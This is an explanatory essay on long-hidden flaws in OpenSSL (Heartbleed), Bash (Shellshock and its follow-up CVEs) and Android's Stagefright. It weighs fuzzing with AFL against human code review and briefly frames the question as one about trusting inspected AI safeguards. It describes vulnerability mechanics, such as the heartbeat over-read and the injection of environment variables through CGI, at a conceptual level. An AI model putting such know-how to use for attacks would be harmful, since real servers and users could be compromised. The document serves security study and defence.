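# Long-hidden security flaws in widely reviewed code, and what fuzzing revealed in OpenSSL, Bash and Android

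## The three cases, and how code is reviewed and fuzzed

In 2014 and 2015, researchers reported serious security flaws in three pieces of software that hundreds of millions of people depended on. OpenSSL is a library (ready-made code that other programs use) that encrypts traffic between web servers and their visitors. Bash is the program that interprets typed commands on most Linux systems. Stagefright is the library that handles video and audio on Android phones. The source code of all three was public, and many capable people had reason to read it.

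Writers on software security often cite these cases to argue that the flaws sat for years in code that experts were free to inspect, until fuzzing exposed them. Fuzzing means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs and watching for signs of failure. The argument also matters for AI safeguards, which are measures meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as a refusal policy, a monitor or an isolated test environment. People often judge these safeguards by inspecting them. If expert inspection failed badly on OpenSSL, it is fair to ask how much to trust it for AI safeguards.

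Two parties found Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw, and one of them was a person reading code, Neel Mehta of Google. Vamosi is therefore at best half right when he says in *Hunting The Next Heartbleed*, a podcast episode from ForAllSecure, which sells fuzzing tools, that the flaw lay unknown for two years "until fuzz testing exposed it". *The Anatomy of a Heartbleed*, from the same company, credits the discovery to "two independent fuzz testing organizations", but a few lines later quotes Mehta on his "laborious auditing of OpenSSL".

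### When the flaws entered the code, and who found them

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do what its owners forbid. Each publicly known vulnerability gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. Latency is the time between a flaw entering the code and somebody reporting it. In the table below, AFL stands for American Fuzzy Lop, a fuzzer that the security researcher Michal Zalewski wrote.

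| Case | Software | Introduced | Reported | Latency | Who found it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) | OpenSSL | 31 December 2011 | 1 April 2014 | 2 years 3 months | Neel Mehta of Google, by reading the code; separately, engineers at Codenomicon, with a fuzzing tool |
| Bash follow-up bugs (five CVE numbers) | Bash | Mostly unknown; open to attack from August 1989 at the earliest | Late September 2014 | 25 years at most; perhaps only a few for CVE-2014-6278 | Michal Zalewski, with AFL (the two most serious); Tavis Ormandy, Florian Weimer and Todd Sabin (the other three) |
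| Stagefright (ten bugs, seven CVE numbers) | Android's media library | Unknown for each bug; the library dates from 2009 | April and May 2015 | Under six years | Joshua Drake: five by reading code near crashes, five with AFL |

The Heartbleed dates are the firmest. Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student in Germany, wrote the faulty code, and one of OpenSSL's core developers added it on the last day of 2011. Mehta found the flaw on about 21 March 2014 and reported it on 1 April, according to Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish testing company, found it on 2 April, according to Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*. The latency is about ten weeks shorter if counted from the first public release with the flaw, on 14 March 2012.

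People use the name Shellshock for several Bash bugs. The original one, CVE-2014-6271, came in with a feature that lets one copy of Bash pass functions (named bundles of commands) to another. Wheeler (2014), in *Shellshock*, traces the feature through Bash's change log to 5 August 1989, and notes that many early reports wrongly gave 1992. Ramey (2014), the program's maintainer, confirmed in *Re: when was shellshock introduced* that the feature dates from early August 1989 and was first released in version 1.03. By his own account in *Re: Shellshock timeline*, Stéphane Chazelas (2014) found the flaw on the morning of 12 September 2014, 25 years after it was introduced, and reported it that afternoon. He seems to have found it by reasoning rather than fuzzing. Wheeler writes that Chazelas had been thinking about a bug he had found earlier, in a different library, that involved the same kind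 of variable.

The five follow-up bugs came to light in the days after the first repair. *Re: more bash parser bugs* (Zalewski, 2014) lists them in order with their finders. Zalewski found the last two and announced the details on 1 October in *the other bash RCEs* (2014). He guessed there that one of them, CVE-2014-6278, might date only from a change to Bash 4.2 a few years earlier, though he had not looked into it closely, and he gave no age for the other, CVE-2014-6277. The 25 years in the table is therefore a maximum, since no outsider could have reached the buggy code by this route before August 1989, however old the code was. The claim that fuzzing exposed a 25-year-old flaw in Bash confuses Chazelas's bug with the ones Zalewski found by fuzzing, unless CVE-2014-6277 turns out to be that old.

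Drake (2015), in *Stagefright*, does not date any of the ten bugs he reported, but he does give the history of the library, which was added to Android's code during work on version 2.0 in 2009 and became the default media engine in version 2.3. Kerner (2015), in *Android Stagefright Flaw Puts Hundreds of Millions of Users at Risk*, reports that the problem affects version 2.2 (2010) and later, but any single bug could be much newer than the library. Not all ten were completely unknown before Drake reported them. On 28 July 2014, eight months earlier, someone had added a check against three of them to Android's code, but it did not work.

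### What goes wrong in memory

Most of these flaws are mistakes in how programs use memory. A computer's memory is like a long row of numbered boxes, each holding one byte, a number from 0 to 255. When a program needs to store something, it sets aside a run of boxes called a buffer. For a name of eight letters, that might be boxes 100 to 107. In C and C++, the languages used for most of OpenSSL, Bash and Stagefright, nothing automatically keeps the program inside those eight boxes, so the programmer has to write the check.

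A buffer over-read happens when the check is missing and the program reads past the end. If it copies 20 boxes, starting at box 100, and sends them to whoever asked, the recipient gets the eight-letter name and then the contents of boxes 108 to 119, which might be part of somebody else's password. Usually nothing breaks, and the owner of the machine sees no sign of the over-read. Heartbleed was a flaw of this type. Wheeler stresses that the type was familiar and that the repair took only a few lines of code.

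An integer overflow happens when the result of a calculation is too large for the space meant to store it. One byte can hold numbers up to 255, and then the count starts again from 0, so a program that adds 250 and 10 and stores the result in one byte gets 4. (Programs often use four bytes for a number, and the count then wraps at 4,294,967,296.) If that result was meant to be the size of a buffer, the program sets aside 4 bytes and then writes 260, the last 256 of them over other data. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can sometimes take over the program. Subtraction can wrap the other way, so that 3 minus 5 gives 254, which programmers call an underflow. Drake's ten bugs are six overflows, three underflows and one over-read.

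The original Shellshock flaw and CVE-2014-6278 let an outsider insert commands into a piece of text, which Bash then ran. They are a different sort of mistake because neither depends on the attacker corrupting memory.

### How people review code

Code review means people reading source code to find faults. In some reviews, one programmer proposes a change, and another, usually someone with authority over the project, reads it before it goes in and either accepts it or sends it back. The reviewer has a limited amount of new code to read and can question its author, but mainly checks whether the change does what the author wanted. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed Seggelmann's code in this way, did not notice the missing check and accepted it.

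An audit is a review of code already in use, in which someone looks for faults, often with an attacker's aims in mind. Mehta found Heartbleed during an audit. Auditors have no new change to focus on, so they must choose where to look, which can be very hard. In the abstract for his 2015 DEF CON talk, *Stagefright*, Drake puts Android's source code at tens of gigabytes and calls a thorough review of it "arguably impossible". He limited himself to one video format in one library. Bash is far smaller, at about 116,000 lines by Wheeler's count, but few people thought of it as a target.

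The two kinds of review give different evidence about the claim on expert readers. When a reviewer approves a bad change, we learn something about how well people read code. A flaw's survival in code that nobody audited mostly shows how little of that code people read, and the number of years it survived tells us nothing about their skill.

### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing goes back to 1988, when Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin had his students feed random characters to standard Unix programs. Roughly a quarter to a third of the programs crashed or hung. But purely random input tests little of the code in many programs. A video player that requires a certain pattern in the first few bytes of a file, for example, will reject nearly every random file without running the code that handles the rest of it.

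Trying every input is also impractical. Wheeler calculates that a program that just adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, and that a fast processor would need about 13.5 sextillion years to try them all. Building a good fuzzer therefore depends on choosing which inputs to try, and there are three common ways to do this.

The simplest fuzzing method is random mutation. The fuzzer repeatedly changes random bytes in a valid file and runs the program on the result. Practitioners call this dumb fuzzing, and Drake began with it on Stagefright. It is easy to set up, but many of the damaged files fail for trivial reasons.

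Format-specific generation starts instead from a description of what a valid input looks like. The fuzzer can then build an otherwise valid message with one error, such as a stated length larger than the message itself. Blanda (2015), in *Fuzzing Android*, writes that practitioners regard this as the only acceptable approach for complex protocols, although his own work on Android combined it with dumb fuzzing. But somebody has to write the description for each format, and the fuzzer tends to miss whatever the description leaves out.

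Coverage-guided fuzzing, the kind AFL does, gets some of the same benefit without a description. The fuzzer records which parts of the program run on each input. It keeps any input that makes the program take a new path, and mutates it to produce more inputs. Over many rounds, the inputs reach deeper into the code.

A fuzzer also needs seeds and a harness, which are central to much of the later argument about these cases. A seed is a valid starting input that the fuzzer varies. Zalewski gave AFL a single short function definition for Bash, and Drake's first seed for Stagefright was a 25-kilobyte video clip. If a seed never uses some feature, the fuzzer may take a very long time to produce an input that does. The harness is the small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Zalewski's placed each input in one of the variables that Bash reads when it starts, then launched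 Bash. The fuzzer will not test a given piece of code until somebody decides that the code is worth a harness.

A test also needs an oracle, a signal that something went wrong, and for most fuzzers that signal is a crash. This seriously limits what they can find. In the example of the 20 boxes, the program leaks part of a password and carries on normally, so the fuzzer moves to the next input. A partial remedy is a sanitizer, a set of checks compiled into the program that turn a silent memory error into a visible crash. The best known is AddressSanitizer, or ASan. Zalewski describes one of the Bash follow-up bugs, CVE-2014-7187, as "non-crashing", and without some such memory check a fuzzer could trigger it repeatedly and report nothing. But a sanitizer detects only memory errors, so a program that handles memory perfectly and gives a stranger the wrong file will pass. A human reader has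 a broader oracle, an idea of what the code ought to do, but applies it much more slowly and less reliably.

### Four views of the cases

People have drawn at least four lessons from this record. Some hold that automated search outperforms human readers, and their best evidence is AFL's results with Bash. Others reply that hardly anyone had read the code, as Seggelmann complained about OpenSSL in The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014). Drake let a fuzzer run while he read the code around its crashes, which supports the view that search and reading work best together. Still others think better design matters more than any method of detection. Among them is the security researcher Kaminsky (2014), who thought the true lesson of Heartbleed was that OpenSSL would have been safer if its developers had never added the feature.

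## The view that automated search finds what readers miss: the Bash bugs

People who rank automated search above human reading can point to one week in September 2014. Experienced security researchers looked for mistakes in Bash's parser, which works out the structure of the commands Bash receives, and found three. Michal Zalewski ran the fuzzer AFL on the same code and found two more, which he judged more serious. How much this proves depends on what the researchers had to work with that week and on what AFL did differently.

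### How a stranger's text reached Bash

Every program on a Linux system starts with environment variables, which are named pieces of text it receives from the program that started it. One might hold the user's preferred language. Bash also used these variables in an unusual way, to pass functions from one copy of Bash to another. The first copy wrote the function's text into an environment variable. When the new copy started, it looked through all its variables and imported as a function any value that began with the characters `() {`.

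Chazelas, drawing on the old change log, writes that Bash imported a function by replacing the equals sign between a variable's name and its value with a space, then interpreting the result. Normally the value held only a function definition. But Bash did not stop at the closing brace, so it immediately ran any command that followed. This was CVE-2014-6271, the original Shellshock flaw.

The flaw was dangerous because some programs copy text from outsiders into particular environment variables, on the assumption that it will stay plain data. Web servers that follow an old convention called CGI do this with parts of each visitor's request, such as the name of the visitor's browser. If the program behind the web page used Bash, even indirectly, Bash's import code processed the visitor's text. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, listed other routes, including the software that sets up a computer's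 network connection, some mail servers and restricted remote logins. Wheeler thinks the danger was hard to see partly because anyone who can set arbitrary environment variables usually controls the program already.

### How Chazelas found the original flaw

Neither fuzzing nor code review in the usual sense played a part in this discovery. Chazelas wrote that he had not seen any attack or looked at Bash's code. He gave his fullest account in an answer to Mitha (2014), *how was the shellshock bash vulnerability found*, but warned that he could not remember his exact train of thought.

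In July 2014 Chazelas had reported a flaw in the standard C library on Linux that involved environment variables for language settings. A common configuration of SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, accepts any variable whose name starts with "LC_" from the person logging in, without checking its contents. Chazelas thought Bash was far too complex to put behind such a login, and wondered what else could go wrong. He vaguely remembered that Bash passed functions through environment variables, with parentheses in the variable's name.

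He almost dropped the idea, because it seemed that an attacker could at most redefine a command whose name began with "LC_", and there are no such commands. Then he wondered how Bash read the functions back in. He exported one and found that he had misremembered the format, and that the parentheses were in the value. Next he hid a harmless command in a variable's name, and Bash ran it. Bash also ran a command hidden in the value, which was much worse because an attacker could then use any variable.

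The most famous Bash flaw, Shellshock, is therefore not evidence for automated search. Chazelas found it by guessing from the outside how a feature worked and checking his guess with a few commands. The evidence for automated search starts twelve days later, when the flaw became public.

### From the first patch to Zalewski's announcement

Ramey, Bash's maintainer, wrote a first patch within hours of Chazelas's report on 12 September, but Chazelas says it was "easily bypassed". He, Ramey and security staff from several Linux distributors then worked through more versions in private and discussed, among other things, whether to harden Bash further. The patch Ramey released on 24 September made Bash stop at the end of the function definition. But Bash still parsed every variable that began with `() {`, so outsiders could still send the parser text of their choice.

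Somebody pointed this out privately to Florian Weimer of Red Hat. About two and a half hours after the announcement, according to Wheeler's timeline, Weimer publicly warned that any bug in the parser could now cause "another critical issue". Tavis Ormandy of Google proved him right that evening with CVE-2014-7169, a bug involving redirection, the shell feature that sends a command's output to a file. A malformed redirection made the parser look for the file's name past the end of the outsider's text, in the command that Bash was supposed to run. Bash then created a file with that command's name instead of running the command.

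Todd Sabin and Weimer soon independently found CVE-2014-7186, a bug in how Bash handled here-documents, which are blocks of text in a script that serve as input to one of its commands. Bash tracked these in a fixed-length list, and a function with about a dozen of them could overrun it. Weimer also found CVE-2014-7187, where Bash miscounted by one if a function had 129 nested loops. Zalewski thought both bugs were probably useless to an attacker.

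Ramey fixed Ormandy's bug on 26 September, and a day later he adopted a change by Weimer that kept outsiders' text away from the parser. Zalewski had meanwhile begun fuzzing Bash with AFL. He reported two more bugs privately to vendors, then published the details on 1 October. The same day, Böck (2014), in *more bash parser bugs (CVE-2014-6277, CVE-2014-6278)*, reported that he could still trigger both in a fully patched Bash, although Weimer's change probably made them harmless. Ramey replied within eight minutes that he already had patches for both.

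### How AFL searches

Zalewski (2014) described how AFL works in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*, less than three months after the Bash run. He also wrote a longer technical paper, which survives as *Technical Details* in AFL++, a later version of AFL that other developers maintain.

AFL begins by adding instructions to the program under test when somebody compiles it. The extra instructions go mainly at branches, the points where a program can continue in more than one way. Each of these points gets a random number as a label. AFL also sets aside a map of 65,536 counters, each one byte in size. Whenever the program moves from one labelled point to the next, the extra instructions work out a position in the map and add one to the counter there:

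position = current label XOR previous label

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so the same step through the program always uses the same counter. In a program with 10,000 branch points, about 7 percent of steps share a counter with a different step. The formula above also gives the same position for a step from A to B as for a step from B to A. Later versions of AFL fix this by halving each label before storing it as the previous one, but Zalewski's description of December 2014 does not include this change.

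AFL records steps because a list of the points visited would not show their order. Suppose one input takes a program through points A, B, C, D and E, and another takes it through A, B, D, C and E. The program visits the same five points both times, but only the second input makes it go straight from B to D. Zalewski reasons that security flaws come more often from an unexpected change of state than from merely reaching a new piece of code.

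The counters also record how often each step happened. AFL sorts the counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It treats a loop running twice instead of once as new behaviour, but ignores a change from 47 to 48 because both counts fall in the same range.

AFL works through a queue of inputs, which at first holds only the seeds. It takes the next input and cuts out any parts it can remove without changing the path through the program. Then it makes many altered copies and runs the program on each. If a copy produces a step that AFL has not seen before, or moves a counter into a new range, AFL adds it to the end of the queue. It discards the other copies. Inputs stay in the queue after AFL has copied them, so the search can follow several features of a format even when no single input could contain them all.

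AFL alters each input in a fixed order. It first flips the bits one after another, then adds and subtracts small numbers, then inserts values that often cause trouble, such as zero or the largest number an integer can hold. It then makes several random changes at a time, including insertions, deletions and splices of two inputs from the queue. Zalewski explains in *Binary fuzzing strategies* (2014) that he put the orderly changes first to get the simplest test cases. None of these steps uses any knowledge of what the input means, so AFL's progress depends entirely on which altered copies it keeps.

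Zalewski measured how much that choice mattered on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to files. AFL started from a dummy text file in one experiment, and in the other it started from a valid list of changes and used only the orderly alterations.

| Which altered copies the fuzzer keeps | Distinct steps reached from a dummy file | Distinct steps reached from a valid file |
|---|---|---|
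| None (starting file only) | 163 | 717 |
| None (blind fuzzing) | 265 | 1,409 |
| Those that reach a new place | 1,130 | 1,649 |
| Those that take a new step | 2,070 | 1,734 |
| Those that take a new step or change a count's range | 2,597 | 2,040 |

AFL's full method reached almost ten times as many steps as blind fuzzing when it started from the dummy file, but only about 1.4 times as many when it started from the valid one. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from making up for a poor seed. These figures also come from AFL's inventor and cover only one program. In *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* (2022), Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues complained that many of AFL's design choices were still untested.

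Other reports give some support to this view. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski used AFL to test a program that reads JPEG images, starting from a file that contained only the word "hello". The program rejected that file at once, but AFL went on to build valid JPEGs from it. Gutmann (2016) retells that experiment and adds one of his own. He started AFL on his code with an encryption key file in one format and found it running the code for a completely different format.

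### From one function definition to two new bugs

For Bash, Zalewski used this seed, a valid and harmless function definition:

`() { foo() { foo; }; >bar; }`

It defines a function that, if called, would define another function and then create an empty file named "bar". Zalewski says he ran AFL unmodified for "a couple of hours on a single core". His more detailed account implies somewhat longer, with a few hours before the first new crash and a few more before the second discovery. Either time is short compared with the week or so without a new path that Zalewski takes as a sign that a search is probably finished.

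AFL derived around 1,000 distinct inputs from the seed, and the opening `() {` remained intact. If a mutation damaged those characters, Bash no longer treated the variable as a function and ran no new code, so AFL discarded the copy.

Zalewski did not publish the inputs in between, but the search could have reached the code for here-documents through a series of small mutations. In Bash, `>` sends output to a file, `<` takes input from a file, and `<<` starts a here-document. The character codes for `>` and `<`, 62 and 60, differ in a single bit, so AFL's first round of bit flips would have changed the seed's `>bar` into `<bar`. AFL keeps that copy because it sends the parser down a new branch. Eventually a random insertion adds a second `<`, the parser enters the here-document code, and AFL keeps that copy too. If another mutation removes the semicolon before the redirection, the here-document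 becomes attached to the inner function, as it was in the input that exposed CVE-2014-6277.

AFL also hit three of the four Bash flaws already public, including Ormandy's bug and the overrun list of here-documents. Its ranges for counts may explain why it found the overrun. AFL treats an input with two here-documents as new, and also one with three, four or eight, so the search can move in small steps towards the dozen or so that cause the overrun. No such steps lead to the 129 nested loops of CVE-2014-7187, because AFL treats all counts from 32 to 127 as the same. That bug also does not crash Bash, so it could well be the flaw that AFL missed. Zalewski does not say which one it missed, though, and it could instead have been the original Shellshock flaw, if his copy of Bash already had the first patch.

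#### CVE-2014-6277: uninitialised memory

When Bash reads a redirection, it creates a small record in memory, with a field for the address of the word that marks the end of a here-document. On one path through the parser, Bash created the record but never filled in this field, which kept whatever bytes had been in that memory before. Bash later treated those bytes as an address and tried to copy text from it. The address was usually invalid, so Bash crashed, which is the kind of failure AFL detects.

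On many systems an attacker could choose the leftover bytes. Zalewski thought this made the bug exploitable, though he did not develop a full attack. Bash measured the text at the address, set aside a buffer of that size, and then copied the text. If an attacker pointed the address at memory that was changing, the text could grow between the measuring and the copying. Zalewski's demonstration program set aside 2 bytes and copied 28 into them. Some builds of Bash fill new memory with a fixed pattern, which makes the attack much harder, but many Linux distributions had that protection turned off.

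#### CVE-2014-6278: command injection

This bug was simpler to exploit but harder to explain, and Zalewski admitted that he was not entirely sure what went wrong inside Bash. It involves command substitution, a feature that runs one command and inserts its output into another. When an attacker nested these substitutions in a certain way inside a redirection, the parser stopped partway through without properly resetting its state, then ran whatever text came next as a command. This had the same effect as the original Shellshock flaw, and the attack worked on computers that had only the first patches.

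A program can run an attacker's command without crashing, so a fuzzer needs other signs to detect this kind of flaw. In a mailing list post on 30 September, Zalewski named three signs of failure: a crash, a new file, or the start of another program. He did not say which one exposed CVE-2014-6278, but a new file or an unexpected program seems most likely. The seed contains an instruction to create a file, and Bash should never carry out the instructions inside a function while importing it, so a new file would show that Bash had run text it should only have stored.

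But AFL reported only crashes and hangs, as one user noted in reply to Zalewski's December description. Someone had to decide that a new file indicated a bug and check for one, either in the harness or by eye. If the bug was found that way, the oracle depended partly on Zalewski's own idea of what Bash should do. He had also included a redirection in the seed, and both new bugs involve redirections.

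### How far the result counts against readers

Six Bash flaws received CVE numbers in those weeks. AFL found five of them, and people using other methods found four. AFL's lead was narrow, and the other methods included more than reading code. Chazelas experimented by hand. Neither Zalewski nor Wheeler explains how Ormandy, Sabin and Weimer found their bugs, but one of Weimer's shows up only under a memory checker, so he was presumably running Bash as well as reading it.

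Those researchers also had at most a few days before Zalewski, working in parallel, found his bugs, and they spent part of that time writing and testing repairs. Once Weimer's change was in place, remaining mistakes in the parser were no longer dangerous, so there was less reason to hunt for them. A good auditor with a free month might have found both bugs, but nobody compared such an audit with the automated search.

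How long the bugs survived does not help the case for fuzzing either. CVE-2014-6278 may have been only a few years old, and however old each bug was, fuzzers had missed it for as long as readers had. Fuzzing is older than Bash's first public release, but apparently nobody had aimed a fuzzer at the import code. AFL itself was so new that almost nobody had heard of it, as Böck (2015) recalls in *Fuzzing with american fuzzy lop*.

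Bash was also an easy target. Zalewski noted that its syntax is terse and its parser tolerant. Both help a fuzzer, because changing one character can turn a valid command into a different valid command. Many file formats are much stricter, and he told users that AFL was unlikely ever to build a PNG image from nothing.

Supporters of automated search can reply that the scrutiny that week was intense and still missed both bugs. The researchers knew which code to examine and expected to find more. On 26 September Wheeler told Bash's developers that the parser was certain to contain many other vulnerabilities. The group that prepared the first patch had twelve days to work on a single feature without publicity, but its patch still left the parser exposed to input from strangers. AFL, which anybody could download, then found a flaw as easy to exploit as the original one while running on one processor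 core, and its inventor did not need to understand the flaw to find it.

This is a good reply, but it supports a limited conclusion. Once people knew that outsiders could reach the parser, a few hours of fuzzing turned up serious mistakes that several experts had not reported after days of work. It does not show that fuzzing would have led anyone to Bash in the first place. Chazelas got there by thinking about a feature that most users had never heard of. Zalewski thought the original flaw would have been obvious to anyone with a background in Unix security who read about function exports in a book on Bash. He blamed the long delay on the small overlap between people who knew about the feature and people who knew about attacks, rather than on the quality of anyone's reading: "With no convincing reason to study or test the code, nobody did."

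## The view that the code was open but scarcely read: Heartbleed in OpenSSL

Zalewski's explanation for the Bash flaws, that nobody had a reason to study the code, fits OpenSSL less well. OpenSSL keeps traffic secret, and strangers can reach it through the web servers that use it, so attackers and defenders both had an obvious reason to read the code. People who defend human review reply that hardly anyone did, because almost nobody would pay for the work, and that a skilled reader found Heartbleed soon after he started looking. Much of the record supports them, but the man who approved the faulty change had read it.

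### What Raymond claimed about many eyes

The belief that public code is safe often rests on a slogan by the programmer Eric Raymond: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." It comes from *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, in which he tried to explain why Linux worked so well with so many loosely organised people changing it. Raymond called the slogan "Linus's Law" because Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, treated his users as fellow developers and released new versions often, sometimes more than once a day in 1991.

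Raymond's fuller version is more careful, because it allows for exceptions and requires a large crowd. He wrote that if a program has enough testers and co-developers, they will pin down almost every problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to someone. He also passed on a correction from Torvalds, who said that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is "the bigger challenge". Raymond noted that contributors select themselves, since anyone who sends in a reasonable fix has cared enough to use the program and learn how it works.

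Raymond's argument depends little on people reading code for its own sake. He thought that more users find more bugs because each stresses the program in a different way, and eventually it misbehaves for one of them. Heartbleed was very unlikely to be found this way. Ordinary software sends well-formed heartbeat messages, and OpenSSL answered those correctly, so millions of people could use it every day without seeing a fault. To find the bug, someone had to send a malformed message on purpose or read the code with such a message in mind.

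The slogan's defenders added conditions after Heartbleed. Meshed Insights' *Heartbleed and Lessons Learned* (2014) held that Raymond's idea survives as long as many people are reading the code and understand what they see. That is sensible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because any missed bug can be taken as proof that too few qualified people looked. *Heartbleed 101*, by Carvalho, DeMott and colleagues (2014), was firmer, stating that security testing takes directed effort under any licence and that belief in a protective "community" can do harm. To test the view fairly, we need to know who read the heartbeat code and when.

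### How a heartbeat message leaked memory

OpenSSL implements the encryption protocol TLS, which many people still call SSL, the name of an older version. A TLS connection can stay open while neither side has anything to send. To check that the other side is still there, one side can send a short message called a heartbeat, and the other must send back an exact copy of its contents.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, described the message format on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. The message has four fields, shown here for a legitimate request and for an attack, both with the four-byte payload "bird".

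| Field | Size | Honest request | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 1 byte | "request" | "request" |
| Payload length | 2 bytes | 4 | 65,535 |
| Payload | Whatever the sender chooses | bird | bird |
| Padding (filler) | At least 16 bytes | 16 bytes | 16 bytes |
| **True size of the message** | | **23 bytes** | **23 bytes** |

The two messages differ only in the number the sender declares. Two bytes can hold numbers up to 65,535, so an attacker can claim a payload of about 64 kilobytes.

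When the attack message arrived, OpenSSL read its type and declared length. It set aside a buffer big enough for a reply of that length and copied 65,535 bytes into it, starting at the "b" of "bird". The first four bytes were the payload and the next 16 were the padding. The other 65,515 came from the server's memory beyond the message, and OpenSSL sent them to the attacker.

Those bytes might hold passwords, other visitors' data or the server's private key, which an attacker could use to impersonate the site and perhaps decrypt old traffic. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, set up a vulnerable server and challenged the public to steal its key. Two people did so within days, according to The Register.

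OpenSSL had the information it needed to refuse. Each heartbeat arrives inside a larger unit called a record, and OpenSSL had already stored the record's true length. The essential part of the repair compares the two numbers:

```
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;
```

Despite its name, the variable `payload` holds the declared length. The code adds up the sizes of the four fields and compares the total with the record's true length, which is the long expression on the right. For the legitimate request, the sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 16 = 23, which equals the true length, so OpenSSL replies. For the attack, the sum is 1 + 2 + 65,535 + 16 = 65,554, which exceeds the true length, so OpenSSL drops the message. The full fix also rejects messages too short to hold even an empty payload, and makes the same changes in a second file, which handles a variant of TLS called DTLS.

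This rule appears in the heartbeat standard, *RFC 6520* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), of which Seggelmann was the first author. The standard came out two months after OpenSSL accepted his code and a few weeks before the release. A reader in the discussion under Slashdot's *Heartbleed Coder* quoted the rule, under which the receiver must silently discard any message whose declared payload length is too large, and mocked him for failing to follow his own document.

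### Why an absent line is hard to notice

A reader can at least see a wrong line. GoToFail, a flaw in Apple's TLS code that became public in February 2014, came from a repeated `goto` instruction that made the program skip a check. OpenSSL's heartbeat code read the length, set aside a buffer and copied the payload. A reader could check each of these steps and see nothing wrong, because the fault was a missing step between them.

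The variable names made the bug harder to spot. The line that leaked the data was `memcpy(bp, pl, payload)`, in which `pl` marks where the payload starts and `payload` is a number supplied by a stranger. Someone skimming it will probably take it to mean "copy the payload", which is what the standard requires. One reader of Green's blog complained that names with swapped meanings hide such bugs from reviewers, and suggested that better names might have reminded the programmer to check the length before allocating memory. Another wanted OpenSSL to clear each new buffer. Both looked for the fault in the wrong place, even though they had the fix in front of them. The reply buffer was the right size and the copy filled it completely, but the problem was where the copied bytes came from.

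Programmers often check how thorough their tests are with coverage tools, which report any lines that the tests never run. Wheeler points out that a perfect coverage score would not have exposed Heartbleed either, because the flaw was missing code and the tools can report only on lines that exist.

To find a missing check, a reader needs a specific question in mind. Carvalho and colleagues trace Heartbleed to misplaced trust in a number from outside the program, and say that keeping track of which data is trustworthy would have prevented it. For a reader, that means following the declared length to the place where OpenSSL uses it and checking whether any code verified it on the way. This takes a few minutes for one number but far longer for a whole library, so it matters a great deal how many people were doing it.

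### From Seggelmann's submission to the release

Seggelmann was at Münster University of Applied Sciences when he submitted the heartbeat code. Henson (2011) added it to OpenSSL at 22:59 UTC on 31 December 2011, a minute before midnight in Germany, with the note "Reviewed by: steve". The timestamp shows when Henson committed the code, not when either man worked on it, although some people concluded that Seggelmann had written it during the New Year's celebrations.

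Before the release, on 27 February 2012, Henson (2012) committed a second heartbeat change from Seggelmann, which fixed mistakes in how the code handled padding. The padding comes directly after the payload in each message, so both men were again working very close to the missing check, but neither noticed that it was missing.

OpenSSL 1.0.1 came out in March 2012 with heartbeats turned on by default. Green notes that security professionals were then urging website owners to adopt newer versions of TLS, which helped the faulty version spread. Operating system distributors also passed it on to their users. The Register suspected that only Seggelmann and Henson had studied the code before distributors shipped it. Schneier writes that none of the thousands of large companies using OpenSSL reviewed it afterwards.

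Steve Marquess, who ran the OpenSSL Software Foundation, which raised money for the developers, described the problem differently. In his April 2014 essay *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*, which Zeus News reproduces in full, he argued that many security researchers had gone through OpenSSL "with a fine tooth comb" over the years and missed a bug that any of them would have been proud to find.

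His evidence is the academic papers and security advisories about OpenSSL, but those show only that people examined some part of a library that, by The Register's count, had 429,699 lines. The heartbeat code was a new and minor feature, and Marquess names nobody who read it between the release and March 2014. He also told a journalist, in an article that Portside carries, that OpenSSL had never had a security audit. The US government paid for repeated official validations of OpenSSL's cryptography, but in his view these only distorted the code to meet peculiar requirements and did nothing for its overall quality. A reader of Green's blog adds that they covered only the encryption routines. The expert attention OpenSSL did get therefore probably went mostly to parts other than the heartbeat code.

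### One full-time developer

Wheeler writes that one person, Henson, worked on OpenSSL full-time when Heartbleed was disclosed. The OpenSSL Software Foundation received about $2,000 a year in outright donations and earned nearly all its other income from contract work at $250 an hour. Its annual revenue had never passed $1 million.

The purpose of OpenSSL's funding probably mattered as much as the small amount. Customers paid for new features, official validations, or help with their own systems. According to Marquess, these contracts, with very few exceptions, did not fund code review or general maintenance.

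More money would not have solved this at once. Marquess had about $100,000 in signed contracts but nobody free to do the work, and he had to turn some customers away. Few people had the right skills, and most of those who did had other jobs. After the disclosure, some 200 well-wishers sent about $9,000 in a week. He thought the project needed at least six full-time developers, paid for by the companies and governments that relied on OpenSSL. The Conversation's *How the Heartbleed bug reveals a flaw in online security* (2014) also blamed the large technology businesses for not funding better auditing or a replacement when they could have.

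Seggelmann gave much the same explanation. In a statement to The Register, he called the bug "a really simple mistake" and said that very few of OpenSSL's many users took an active part in the project. This account is convenient for him, since it shifts some of the blame to people who never looked at the code. But he also said that Henson had reviewed the code and missed the mistake too, and more volunteers elsewhere would not have changed that.

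### Mehta's line-by-line audit

Neel Mehta first talked publicly about his discovery more than six months later, when Gray and Boileau interviewed him in October 2014 for *Risky Business #339*, a security podcast. Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014) reprints a newspaper report that quotes him at length.

Mehta said he had been "going through the [Secure Sockets Layer] stack line by line", mainly because flaws had just been found in other TLS software. GoToFail came to light in February, and a bug in GnuTLS, another free TLS library, in March. He had the impression that such discoveries were speeding up, and wanted to know what state the code was in.

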